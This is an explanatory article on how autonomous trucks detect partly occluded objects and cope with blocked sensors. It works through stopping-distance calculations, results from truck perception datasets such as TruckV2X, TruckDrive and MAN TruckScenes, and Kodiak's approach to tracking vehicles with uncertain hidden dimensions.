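# How self-driving trucks detect partly hidden objects and cope with blocked sensors

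## Hidden objects, obstructed sensors and the stopping distance of a truck

A self-driving truck is a heavy goods vehicle in which software does the steering, accelerating and braking. The software continuously tracks the vehicles, people and debris around the truck using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). This part of the system, called perception, turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Perception has to keep working when another vehicle blocks the view of an important object, and when mud, ice or a fault blocks or disables some of the truck's sensors. Self-driving cars face both problems too, but a loaded truck needs far more road to stop, so it has to recognise the same object from further away.

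Most of the difficulties appear in one highway scene. A loaded truck is travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) on a wet, straight, level road. A car is driving 85 m ahead of it, and a second car has broken down in the same lane, 170 m ahead of the truck. The truck's main camera sits behind the windscreen, 2.2 m above the road. Each car is 1.5 m high, so from the camera's position the moving car hides the lowest 0.8 m of the stopped one, about half its height. A passing lorry has also thrown dirty spray over another of the truck's cameras.

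The stopped car is partially occluded because another vehicle hides part of it. If a tall van took the moving car's place, the occlusion would be full. No light from the stopped car would reach the camera, so a better detector would not help. The truck could only use an earlier detection of the car, get information from another source, or drive slowly enough to respond safely when the car came into view. The dirty water is a sensor blockage. It stays on the sensor as the truck moves and hides whatever is in that part of the view. A blockage that leaves no usable data amounts to sensor loss, which a broken cable can also cause. Spray in the air is a different problem because it weakens every sensor behind it, though some much more than others.

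Many papers use "occlusion" both for mud on a lens and for a pedestrian behind a parked van, which makes their results easy to misread. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), an industry guideline for testing, uses "obstructed view" only when other vehicles, road structures or gradients cut off the line of sight. It lists matter stuck to a sensor and matter floating in the air under separate headings. According to the guideline, a large vehicle directly ahead on a straight road hides one of the surrounding positions where another vehicle might be. On bends, where its angle to the following vehicle changes, it can hide nine.

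### Camera, lidar and radar

A camera is a passive sensor that records incoming light. It captures fine detail and colour, so it can pick out brake lights and lane markings, but software has to estimate distance from the image, and darkness or glare degrades the picture. Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of 3D points that traces the shapes around the truck. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It also measures speed directly from the Doppler shift of the returning wave, so one measurement is enough to tell a stopped car from a moving one, as a Waymo engineer explained to Park (2021) in *Building an Autonomous Truck Driver*. Some newer lidars measure speed as well. Radar has lower resolution, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of ways to combine the three sensors, rates it below both others for classifying objects in detail.

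Older automotive radars also do not measure height, so on highways a bridge and a stationary vehicle beneath it look alike to them. Hinricher, a hardware engineer at the truck developer Kodiak, describes in *Taking self-driving trucks to new dimensions with 4D radar* how the company adopted a radar that measures height for this reason. Hinricher also explains why radar works better than visible light in bad weather. Visible light has a wavelength of 400 to 700 nanometres, smaller than fog particles (about 1,000 nanometres) and raindrops (1 to 2 millimetres), which absorb and reflect it. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres and loses little power passing through them.

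That advantage applies more to water in the air than to water on the sensor. In the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's tables, an even film of water over a radar has a large effect and leads to missed objects. Separate drops can also cause false detections.

*SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024) provides labelled recordings of how spray affects lidar and cameras. On a wet, empty airstrip, a test vehicle followed a car or van at a distance of 20 to 30 m and at speeds from 50 to 130 km/h. As speed increased, fewer lidar points landed on the leading vehicle. Droplets also produced lidar points where there was no object. In the camera images, spray, wiper blades and reflected sunlight partly or completely hid the leading vehicle. The gap was short and the test vehicle was not a truck, so the recordings are little guide to detecting an object at 170 m, which would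 return fewer lidar points even without spray.

### A second sensor beside the first

If a truck has a spare camera 20 cm to the side of the main one, either camera can still view the road when dirt covers the other, unless one splash covers both (a common-cause failure). But the spare doesn't reveal any more of the half-hidden car. A car 1.8 m wide at 85 m blocks the view of a strip 3.6 m wide at 170 m. Moving the camera 20 cm to one side shifts that strip 20 cm the other way, so the stopped car, which is also 1.8 m wide and in the middle of the strip, stays inside it. A lidar in the same place as the camera would also miss the stopped car's lower half.

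A higher viewpoint helps. A sensor on the cab roof, 3 m up, can see over the moving car to the road right at the stopped one, so the whole stopped car is visible. But if the vehicle ahead is another truck, 4 m high and 2.6 m wide, no position on the cab is high enough or far enough to the side to see past it. Daimler and Torc engineers plan for a version of this problem that they call the lost-cargo scenario, in which an object suddenly appears on the road. Park notes that a truck following another truck would have limited forward visibility even with lidar, and a Daimler engineering director told him that there was "no easy answer". Another vehicle can also supply the missing view by radio, and researchers built the simulated dataset *TruckV2X* (2025) for this approach.

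A hidden object may also be visible at another time. The truck may have had a clear view of the stopped car five seconds earlier, or the car in front may change lane and reveal it, though possibly too late. Using a different wavelength helps mainly when water or a thin layer of dirt blocks the view. Sheet metal reflects radio waves as well as light, and although some radar energy can pass underneath a vehicle by bouncing off the road, that is a weak signal to rely on.

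### From raw data to a tracked object

Perception usually works in stages. A detector, now a trained neural network, draws a box around each object it finds in a frame, which is one batch of sensor data. Sensor fusion combines information from several sensors. A tracker then links detections across frames into tracks, which are running estimates of where each object is and how it is moving.

In late fusion, camera, lidar and radar each produce their own detections, and the system then merges the results. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a system of this kind, with a tracker that corrects for the delay between measurement and detection and uses knowledge of how vehicles move. Early fusion merges the data before detection, often in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the vehicle. A grid is convenient but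 takes a lot of computation at long range, because doubling the distance it covers quadruples the number of cells.

Tracking lets the truck follow an object through brief gaps in detection. If the detector misses the stopped car in one frame, the tracker predicts where it should be in the next. Piroli and colleagues found that adding a tracker substantially improved camera detection in their spray recordings, where wipers and water repeatedly interrupted the view. However, tracking can't start until the detector has found the object once, and the predictions get less accurate with every frame that passes without a new measurement.

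*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of camera, lidar and radar faults, reports that fusion can hide a sensor's decline without identifying which sensor is at fault. The object list may look normal even though the truck has lost its redundancy. Finding the fault requires separate diagnostic software.

Researchers score detectors by counting errors. A false negative is a real object that the detector misses, and a false positive is a detection that matches no real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough; a common test divides the area or volume the two boxes share by the total they cover together and requires a result of at least 0.5. Detectors also give each detection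 a confidence score. Lowering the score needed to accept a detection raises recall and usually lowers precision, and average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds in one number. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes, from 0 to 100%.

A mean score can hide large differences between vehicle types. SECOND, a lidar detector that Piroli and colleagues tested, had a mean average precision (mAP) of 52.8% in spray, but its average precision was 96.1% for cars and 9.5% for vans. After the researchers retrained it on a few spray-free scans from the same test vehicle, its mAP rose to 79.2%, so much of the original shortfall came from an unfamiliar sensor position and setting rather than from the spray.

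Neither recall nor mAP measures when a detector first finds an object. If a stopped car is in range for ten seconds at ten frames a second, a detector that misses ten frames has a recall of 90%, whether those frames are scattered or all at the start. A tracker will bridge scattered gaps, but a detector that misses the first ten frames recognises the car a full second late.

### What a second costs

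The stopping distance of a vehicle has two parts. During the delay t between the moment an object becomes recognisable and the moment the brakes take hold, the vehicle covers v·t at its full speed v. It then slows at a rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives a distance of v²/(2a). Together:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

For the truck in the scene, v is 29 m/s. With a delay of 1 second and braking at 3 m/s², the truck covers 29 m before braking and 140 m while braking, about 170 m in all, which puts the stopped car exactly at the limit.

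Each further second of delay adds 29 m to the stopping distance, however good the brakes are. If the perception system recognises the car one second late, the truck hits it at about 13 m/s (30 mph). If the delay is two seconds, the truck hits it at nearly 19 m/s (42 mph).

The braking rate is an assumption, and published figures fall both above and below it. Hinricher gives a loaded truck's comfortable braking distance from 60 mph as 200 m, which implies a rate of 1.8 m/s², and its minimum as at least 75 m, compared with 40 m for a car. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* sets a similar limit in the US, requiring most new loaded tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 m), or at about 4.7 m/s². At 65 mph, these rates give the following stopping distances.

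| Braking | Delay 1 s | Delay 2 s | Delay 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinricher's comfortable rate, 1.8 m/s² | 263 m | 292 m | 321 m |
| Worked example, 3 m/s² | 169 m | 198 m | 227 m |
| NHTSA's legal limit, 4.7 m/s² | 118 m | 147 m | 176 m |

Other published distances agree reasonably well. The US truck regulator FMCSA tells motorists that a fully loaded truck at highway speed needs almost two football fields to stop, or somewhat under 183 m if a field is 100 yards. Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) put the figure at over 150 to 200 m from 120 km/h (75 mph) in *TruckDrive*, a paper presenting a highway dataset recorded from a truck. The formula with the worked example's values gives 219 m at that speed, so their range implies somewhat harder braking, between 3.3 and 4.8 m/s² if the delay is one second. They also calculate that, at 120 km/h, a sensing range of 80 m gives 2.4 seconds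 before the truck arrives, and 100 m gives 3.0. Palladin, Brucker and colleagues (2025), from the same group at Torc Robotics and Princeton, call for a range of at least 250 m above 100 km/h in *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception*, which leaves a margin for planning on top of the stopping distance.

All of these figures assume a good surface, but the road in the scene is wet. Georgia DDS's *2.6 Controlling Speed*, part of the US state's manual for commercial drivers, warns that wet roads can double stopping distance, which would turn 170 m into 340 m. So the conditions that shorten a sensor's range also tend to lengthen the distance the truck needs to stop. The manual advises human drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and the formula can give the equivalent speed for a self-driving truck. If blockage cuts the range at which the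 truck reliably recognises a stopped car to 100 m, it has to slow from 65 to about 48 mph even on a dry road.

### Kinds of evidence

Truck developers mostly publish descriptions of their systems, which establish what the engineers intended and which problems they had considered. A demonstration goes further by showing that the system did something at least once. For example, Hinricher's article has a picture of Kodiak's software tracking vehicles 290 m ahead in the rain. The picture is good evidence that the software can do this, but it doesn't show how often the software fails.

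Simulation lets engineers repeat a scene many times while changing a single condition, including conditions too dangerous to stage on a road. They can also use fault injection, the deliberate corruption of sensor data or hardware functions, both in simulation and on recorded data. Possenti and colleagues released 94 routines that imitate camera, lidar and radar faults at four levels of severity. The value of such tests depends on how closely an artificial fault, such as mud on a sensor, resembles the real one. Recorded data can be used to test detection but not braking, because the recording stays the same whatever the software decides.

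A benchmark makes detectors comparable by scoring them on the same labelled data. It tests only one component under the conditions in the dataset, and a complete vehicle may do better or worse. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, which tested car sensors behind scratched, dirty and badly repaired covers. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced range and the number of returns, but when the team tested whole driver-assistance systems, some shut a feature down, some performed worse, and some showed no effect. Car results about the physics of a sensor apply better to trucks than results that depend on mounting height, range or braking.

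A road record covers real traffic, so it includes combinations of circumstances that nobody thought to simulate. But serious crashes are so rare that demonstrating safety at 95% confidence would take 11 billion miles of driving, according to an estimate cited by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. The association notes that developers would have to repeat such testing whenever they modify the system, and that companies generally keep the results confidential. Investigations of single crashes are often more open. They can establish in detail why a system failed once, but not how often it would fail again.

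## TruckV2X and TruckDrive: what truck datasets show about hidden and distant objects

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the truck maker FAW Jiefang created *TruckV2X* to study how much a tractor-trailer hides from its own sensors and from other road users. The dataset contains sensor data with labelled boxes around objects, so researchers can train detectors on one part and test them on the rest. All the data comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated truck has two lidars and five cameras on the tractor and the same set on the trailer. A car that can share data by radio also records the scenes, as does a roadside unit, a lidar and camera usually mounted on a traffic-light pole. The 64 scenarios total about 37 minutes of traffic.

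### What a trailer hides

The team first measured how much of the area within 30 m is out of a vehicle's view. It was less than 30% for a car, about 1.5 times as much for a tractor-trailer driving straight, and over 70% with the trailer at 90 degrees to the tractor. The hidden area grows in a turn because the trailer's 14 m side swings round and blocks everything behind it. On a straight road, the tractor's sensors face the trailer's front end, which is only 2.7 m wide.

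The team also counted hidden objects within 120 m. The trailer usually hides 0 to 10 objects from the tractor, but 20 to 30 when the truck is turning (an angle of more than 5 degrees at the hitch). The truck also hides 10 to 30 objects from the car and up to 20 from the roadside unit, which has a higher viewpoint.

These counts depend on how much traffic the team put on the streets, so the contrast between straight driving and turning is more informative than the exact numbers. The driving is also slow, mostly under 8 m/s (18 mph). At highway speed the hitch rarely bends as far as 5 degrees. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, for example, a trailer whose axles are 10 m behind the hitch makes an angle of about 1 degree, so a truck on a highway is close to the straight-line case. Its trailer hides traffic behind it, which matters for lane changes, but doesn't affect the view of a stopped car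 ahead.

Large hitch angles are common at the start and end of a journey. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) list roundabouts and narrow intersections among the situations that truck datasets should cover, with particular attention to speeds below 30 km/h. They conclude that existing datasets only partly meet these needs. Both real-world truck datasets in their comparison consist mainly of driving between logistics hubs, so the best data on what a turning trailer hides are currently simulated.

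### Using another vehicle's view

A partner, such as another vehicle or a roadside unit, may have a clear view of an object that is fully hidden from the truck. *TruckV2X* measures how often this happens with the occlusion recovery rate, which is the number of hidden objects that a partner can detect divided by the total number hidden from the vehicle that needs help. If 25 objects are hidden from a truck and a roadside unit can detect 12 of them, the unit's recovery rate is 12/25, or 0.48. If a nearby car can detect 7 of them, its rate is 0.28. The two rates can't be added, because the car and the roadside unit may detect some of the same objects.

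| Objects hidden from | Partner | Typical recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Truck | Above 0.8 in over 60% of cases |
| Car | Roadside unit | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Roadside unit | Truck | Above 0.8 in an even larger share of cases |
| Roadside unit | Car | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Truck | Roadside unit | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Truck | Car | 0.2 to 0.4 |

When a truck and a car share sensor data, the car benefits much more than the truck. Much of what the car can't see is behind the truck, where the truck's sensors have good coverage. The benefit is greatest when the two vehicles are within about 50 m of each other and falls quickly beyond that. The objects hidden from the truck are mostly behind buildings, which often block the car's view too. TruckV2X gives no recovery rate for the tractor and trailer as a pair, although that is the only pairing a truck could always rely on.

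TruckV2X calls the recovery rate a theoretical upper bound on the benefit of sharing data, because the truck can't always use what a partner has in view. The partner's detector has to find the object, the radio message has to arrive in time, and the truck has to locate the object correctly relative to itself. If a message is 0.2 seconds old, a car travelling at 65 mph is already about 6 m from the reported position.

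The team also tested trained lidar detectors, which do make mistakes, and combined data in three ways: by merging the raw lidar points, the partly processed output of each partner's neural network, or the finished boxes. The table gives average precision (AP), counting a box as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 0.5. "Vulnerable" covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Lidar data used | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles | Vulnerable | Mean |
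|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | | | |
| Tractor only | 51.2% | 61.3% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Tractor and trailer, raw points merged | 63.4% | 72.2% | 11.9% | 49.2% |
| *Second comparison* | | | | |
| Whole truck only | 47.4% | 54.0% | 2.9% | 34.8% |
| Truck, car and roadside unit, raw points merged | 63.3% | 70.9% | 9.5% | 47.9% |

Adding the trailer's lidars raised the mean score by about 10 points, and adding the car and the roadside unit raised it by 13. The second and third rows both use the tractor's and trailer's lidars with the raw points merged, yet one scores 49.2% and the other 34.8%. The team probably scored them on different objects. The second comparison probably includes objects that only the car or roadside unit had in view, which lower the truck's score when it works alone. If so, the gains within each comparison are meaningful, but scores shouldn't be compared between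 the two.

The scoring also leaves out the hardest objects, because it excludes any vehicle with fewer than 15 lidar points on it and any pedestrian or rider with fewer than 5. So a car with only a corner of its roof visible may not count, whether or not the detector finds it.

Merging finished boxes worked less well than merging raw points, and the truck detected heavy vehicles slightly less well with merged boxes than with no partner (52.6% against 54.0%). The team attributes this to each partner usually seeing only one side of a large vehicle and so drawing an inaccurate box. Merging these boxes doesn't produce an accurate one, whereas merged points can show the vehicle's full outline. The same should apply to any large object partly hidden from every viewpoint.

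The team acknowledges that the simulation has no sensor noise and little variety in weather. The scores are therefore more useful for judging which partners and methods help than for predicting how well a real truck would detect objects.

### The moving joint between tractor and trailer

A truck can only merge data from its tractor and trailer if it knows where the trailer's sensors are and which way they point. Both change constantly because the trailer pivots at the hitch, flexes, and tilts with its load and under braking. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Mind the Hitch*, using another CARLA dataset in which the truck has three cameras on the tractor and three at the back of the trailer. They trained a neural network, dCAP, to work out the position and direction of the trailer's cameras from the images alone.

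Treating the tractor and trailer as one rigid vehicle gave an average error of 1.28 m in the estimated position of the trailer's rear camera. With dCAP, the error was 0.45 m. The average error in direction fell from 0.148 to 0.042, or from 8.5 to 2.4 degrees if the figures are in radians. At a distance of 50 m, an error of 8.5 degrees shifts an object's estimated position about 7 m to one side, or two lanes. An error of 2.4 degrees shifts it about 2 m, which can still put a car in the wrong lane.

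Zhu and colleagues then gave these estimates to BEVFormer, a camera-only detector. Its average precision was 4.9% with the tractor's cameras alone. Adding the trailer's cameras raised it to 5.8% with the rigid assumption, 10.3% with dCAP, and 12.9% with the exact camera positions from the simulator. Correcting for the hitch therefore brought most of the available benefit, but the detector was poor even with exact positions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BEVFormer's design, which assumes a rigid vehicle. dCAP also takes 1.2 seconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, so in a tight turn the trailer would have moved before the estimate was ready.

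The hitch may also explain a result in *TruckV2X*. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, merging raw points from the tractor and trailer gave an average precision of 48.0% for light vehicles, compared with 60.7% for V2VNet, which merges partly processed data. The team suspected small errors in the relative position of tractor and trailer. However, Zhu and colleagues criticise the dataset for using exact positions from the simulator. If they are right, the errors must have another source. Neither group tested the explanation directly.

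The tractor has a smaller version of the same problem, because its cab moves on its own suspension. Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues (2024) recorded the *MAN TruckScenes* dataset with a real truck whose main sensors are on the cab. They put one motion sensor on the cab and another on the chassis to record how the two move relative to each other, but they warn that cab movement can still affect the calibration.

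### TruckDrive's highway recordings

TruckDrive has real sensors, highway speeds and long distances, all of which the simulations lack. Ghilotti and colleagues recorded it from a semi-truck over two years in eight US states, at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Its 3,828 sequences last 15 to 25 seconds each, and most are from highways. About a tenth were recorded in fog and another tenth in rain or snow. Around 165,000 frames have labels for objects up to 400 m away in 3D and up to 1,000 m away in the camera images.

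The truck carried 37 sensors. Ten lidars, ten radars and eleven cameras observed the surroundings, and the other six measured the truck's own position and motion. Seven of the lidars had a range of up to 400 m and measured speed as well as distance. The other three covered the areas close to the truck, including the sides of the trailer and the space just behind it.

The researchers trained three published detectors on this data and measured their mean average precision (mAP) at different distances. Far3D uses only cameras, TransFusion-L uses only lidar, and BEVFusion combines data from both in a bird's-eye view.

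| Detector | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | Cameras | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

A loaded truck needs about 170 m to stop from 65 mph, and a stopped car at that distance falls in the last column. Far3D, the camera detector, has the best score at close range but finds almost nothing in that column. The two detectors with lidar keep about 70% of their close-range score. The failure to generalise beyond 150 m that Ghilotti and colleagues describe fits Far3D better than the other two. BEVFusion loses nearly 10 points between the first and second columns, then almost none up to 250 m. Its main weakness is low scores at every distance.

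The 22.7% score is an average over nine classes, ranging from semi-trailers to traffic signs and road debris, so it doesn't show what share of cars the detector misses. The researchers don't publish separate scores for cars.

The camera-only detector's performance collapses mostly because it misjudges distance. In a separate test, detectors only had to draw a flat box around each object in the image, and the best one, DINO, scored 43.2% at 150 to 250 m. But the best method for estimating distance from camera images was off by an average of 20 m in that range, even though it used two cameras 1.57 m apart. The best single-camera method was off by about 28 m. The software can therefore often find a distant vehicle in the image but misjudges how far away it is.

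The two detection tests aren't quite comparable. According to the supplement by Ghilotti and colleagues, the image test sorted objects by their height in pixels and converted this to distance using the height of an average car, so a 0.7 m traffic cone 60 m away would count as being 150 to 250 m away. But the gap between 43.2% and 0.3% is far too large for this to explain.

### Memory limits and small objects

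Part of the poor performance comes from how the researchers adapted the detectors to long distances. They had at most eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors, a 2017 design, with 32 GB of memory each. To extend the bird's-eye-view grid, they widened BEVFusion's smallest lidar cells from 7.5 to 15 cm. They also shrank its camera images from 3,848 to 704 pixels across. A car 170 m away is about 35 pixels wide in a full-size image from one of the truck's medium-range cameras, but only about 6 pixels wide after shrinking. If another vehicle hides half of the car, the detector has to recognise it from a strip about 3 pixels wide.

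The coarser processing affects small objects most. Ghilotti and colleagues report that it erases details such as debris and lost cargo, and their project page shows distant lost cargo as an example of what current methods may miss.

A company can use newer processors, keep the full image for distant parts of the road, or design a detector for long range from the start. Palladin and colleagues, from the same group, took the last approach with a model called LRS4Fusion. In TruckDrive it was the best of three models at predicting future lidar scans, but TruckDrive didn't include it in the 3D detection results or test Torc's own driving software. The scores show that detectors designed for city driving need more than retraining to work on a highway, but not how well any company's trucks detect objects.

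### Tracking scores

Ghilotti and colleagues also tested whether software could follow the same object from frame to frame. They scored it with AMOTA (average multi-object tracking accuracy), which builds on a simpler measure called MOTA:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / labelled objects

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. If the tracker misses 70 of 100 labelled objects, reports 12 that don't exist and makes 3 identity switches, its MOTA is 1 − 85/100, or 15%. AMOTA averages this kind of score over a range of settings, from strict ones that accept only confident detections to lenient ones that accept more.

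CenterPoint scored 13.0%, Immortal Tracker 12.8% and the camera-only MUTR3D 6.1%. CenterPoint is a trained neural network and Immortal Tracker uses a simple model of motion, but they scored almost the same because both were limited by the same BEVFusion detections. CenterPoint matched only 21.5% of the labelled objects.

Some of the other 78.5% were probably detected but put in slightly the wrong place. The test required a 3D overlap of at least 0.3, so for a car 4.8 m long, a box of exactly the right size fails if it is more than 2.6 m too far forward or back. A truck 170 m away could begin braking for a car despite an error of that size, so the test is stricter than braking at that distance requires. But a sideways error of 2.6 m would be far too large for judging which lane a car is in.

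TruckDrive's recordings include vehicles that disappear behind others and come back, which makes tracking harder, but the tracking scores don't separate those vehicles from ones that were too far away to detect. Annotators recorded how much of each object was hidden when they drew the boxes in the images, but neither the paper nor its supplement breaks down any tracking or detection score by occlusion. TruckDrive therefore has no published result for a half-hidden car at 170 m, only for all objects at that distance.

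### How datasets grade visibility

Other datasets grade visibility in ways that allow such a breakdown, though their scales differ. KITTI, an influential car dataset from 2012, labels objects as "fully visible", "partly occluded" or "largely occluded", with a fourth label for cases where the annotator couldn't tell. It separately records how much of an object extends beyond the edge of the image. Its benchmark sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard based on occlusion, size in the image and how much the edge cuts off, so a low score on "hard" doesn't measure the effect of occlusion alone.

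nuScenes, a later car dataset, uses percentages. Annotators estimate how much of an object is visible in the images from all six cameras together and choose one of four grades: 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. Each box has its own grade, which can change over time, as the copy of the data format in *Develop Environment* notes. A car coming out from behind a lorry can therefore move up through the grades over a few frames. The stopped car in the highway scene, with 0.7 m of its 1.5 m height showing, would be "partly occluded" in KITTI and in the 40–60% grade in nuScenes.

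MAN TruckScenes uses the nuScenes format, and its lowest visibility grade is for objects that are less than 41% visible. Fent and colleagues found that 39% of all labelled objects had this grade, and they attribute this to long distances and to large vehicles blocking the view. So a truck's sensors often record heavily hidden objects, even when the main sensors are 2.2 m above the road. The dataset has 747 scenes of about 20 seconds each, from highways, logistics terminals and other roads in Germany. One truck recorded them all, so the 39% figure could be different with another sensor layout or in another country.

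Fent and colleagues tested one detector for each type of sensor on objects up to 150 m away. The lidar detector had an mAP of 27%, the radar detector 7% and the camera detector 2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with TruckDrive's, because a detection counted as correct if its centre was close enough to the object's true centre, regardless of overlap. In both sets of results, though, cameras did far worse than lidar when distant objects were included. Scores fell in winter conditions and in tunnels, and the lidar detector did worse in rain and fog.

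A percentage grade doesn't record which part of the object is visible. The upper half of a car includes its rear window and roof, while a strip down one side may include a brake light and a wheel, and one may be much easier for a detector to recognise than the other. The nuScenes grade also measures only how much is visible to the cameras. A lidar mounted a metre higher can have a clear view of a car that is mostly hidden in the images.

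## Kodiak's tracker: estimating a vehicle that is only partly visible

When most of a vehicle is hidden, perception software has to estimate how far the vehicle extends beyond the visible part. This problem is the main example in *Kodiak Vision*, an article by the truck developer Kodiak AI about its perception software. The article is undated, but Kodiak wrote it 18 months into road testing. The company fitted sensors to its first heavy truck in December 2018, according to Jackson's *Kodiak Driver*, a magazine profile, so the article probably describes the design as it was around 2020.

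### The front quarter of a truck

In Kodiak's example, only the front quarter of another truck is in view, but that is strong enough evidence that the software has to account for the vehicle. Assuming a standard length and width is an obvious shortcut, but it discards information about how uncertain the hidden dimensions are. Although Kodiak acknowledges that the shortcut works well at first, it fails for unusual vehicles, such as a truck carrying a wind turbine blade. Engineers then have to add a special rule for each exception, until the rules become too complicated to change.

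Suppose the other truck is pulling out of a side road at 3 m/s, and a parked van hides everything behind its cab. The software assumes a length of 21 m and so puts the truck's centre 10.5 m behind its front bumper. If the truck is really 27 m long, the centre is 13.5 m behind the bumper, and the estimate is wrong by 3 m. In general:

error in centre = (true length − assumed length) / 2

The error at the tail is 6 m, twice the error at the centre, so the truck takes 2 seconds longer than expected to clear the lane. If a turbine blade brings the total length to 60 m, the estimated centre is off by 19.5 m and the tail clears the lane 13 seconds later than expected.

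A wrong length can also produce a wrong speed, because many trackers follow the centre of an object's box. If the rest of the 27 m truck comes into view over 2 seconds, the estimated centre moves back 3 m relative to the bumper. The truck then appears to move at 1.5 m/s, half its real speed.

Kodiak's tracker instead keeps its estimate of the visible surface precise and treats the hidden dimensions as uncertain. It might estimate the bumper's position to within ±0.1 m and the vehicle's length as 21 ± 5 m (each ± is one standard deviation). The centre is then uncertain by about 2.5 m and the tail by 5 m. The self-driving truck can brake based on the bumper's precise position, and allow extra time in case the vehicle is long before assuming that the lane is clear.

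But a length of 21 ± 5 m doesn't cover Kodiak's own 60 m turbine blade. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the blade's length is nearly eight standard deviations from the estimate, which makes it practically impossible. The software would need a wider distribution or a separate hypothesis for very long loads. Kodiak says its tracker keeps likely alternatives alongside the best explanation, but the article doesn't explain how the tracker represents them.

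### From detections to tracks

Kodiak's software begins with dozens of detectors. According to Jackson, some use only camera images or only radar, while others combine data from several sensors before detection. A detector might report that a partial shape is almost certainly a bus or, with low confidence, that something resembles a car's bonnet. Detectors can also report distances, speeds, accelerations and bounding boxes.

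The Kodiak Vision Tracker then combines these reports. Twenty times a second, it uses the new detections to refine its estimates and finds the explanation that best fits all the evidence so far. It sends the software that plans the truck's movements a description of the surroundings, including how likely each conclusion is. If an object's type or position is uncertain, the Tracker can flag it for closer examination or have the truck leave it more room.

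The Tracker never receives the raw data, so engineers can replace a detector or add a sensor without rewriting the Tracker. However, evidence too weak for any detector to report is lost. If a few lidar points land on the roof of a half-hidden car and every detector discards them, the Tracker has nothing to accumulate over time. Aurora, another truck developer, uses raw data in its tracker.

The approach also depends on accurate confidence estimates from the detectors. Combining two independent measurements, each uncertain by 1 m, reduces the uncertainty to about 0.7 m. But if two detectors use the same blurred image, they may make the same mistake, and the real uncertainty stays close to 1 m. Kodiak says it can check detectors after each drive, correct a consistent bias of a few centimetres, and give more weight to the detectors that performed well. The article doesn't describe how the Tracker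 handles errors that detectors share.

### Predicting and updating a track

Kodiak's article contains no equations, but it credits Shannon, Wiener, Kolmogorov and Chapman, pioneers of information theory and state estimation. A Kodiak Robotics job advertisement for a *Senior Robotics Perception Engineer* lists Kalman filtering and multi-object tracking among the relevant skills. So the company's code probably builds on methods like the following, which are textbook formulas and not taken from Kodiak's code.

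A Kalman filter stores a best estimate of an object's position and speed, along with the uncertainty of each. It alternates between predicting where the object will be and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. For a position x along the road, a speed v and a time step Δt, a simplified prediction is:

x_pred = x + v·Δt

σ_pred² = σ_x² + (σ_v·Δt)² + q

Here σ_x and σ_v are the standard deviations of position and speed, and q allows for acceleration that the filter can't predict. The full version also keeps account of how errors in position and speed are related. When a detector reports a position z with a standard deviation of r, the filter updates the estimate:

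K = σ_pred² / (σ_pred² + r²)

x_new = x_pred + K·(z − x_pred)

σ_new² = (1 − K)·σ_pred²

The gain K, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. If the filter predicts that a car is at 100 ± 2 m and a detector reports 103 ± 1 m, K is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The new estimate is 102.4 m, with an uncertainty of 0.9 m.

The same update works for length. Suppose the truck from the side road has come fully into view, and the filter estimates its length at 27 ± 1 m. Another vehicle then hides most of it again, and a detector reports 21 ± 5 m. K is now only 1/26, so the estimate falls by just 0.2 m. The filter therefore mostly keeps an estimate from a good early view when a later view is poor, provided that the detector reports how uncertain the later measurement is.

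### A car hidden for two seconds, then four

If an object disappears completely, the filter has no measurements and can only keep predicting. Imagine a car that passes out of view behind a lorry. Its last measured speed has an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s, and it may be speeding up or braking at a constant but unknown rate, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². If the initial position error is negligible and the other two errors are independent, the position uncertainty after t seconds is:

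σ = √[(0.5·t)² + (½·1.5·t²)²]

After 2 seconds, the speed error contributes 1 m and the acceleration 3 m, for a combined uncertainty of about 3 m. After 4 seconds, they contribute 2 m and 12 m, for a combined uncertainty of about 12 m. Doubling the time almost quadruples the uncertainty because the effect of acceleration grows with the square of time.

An uncertainty of 3 m is less than the length of a car, so a car that reappears near the predicted position is probably the same one. At 12 m, the range within one standard deviation on either side of the prediction is about five car lengths, and in dense traffic it may contain several cars.

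The calculation also understates the danger of hard braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for 2 seconds ends up 12 m behind where constant speed would have taken it. That distance is almost four standard deviations, so the filter would assign it an extremely low probability, even though hard braking is what the truck most needs to prepare for.

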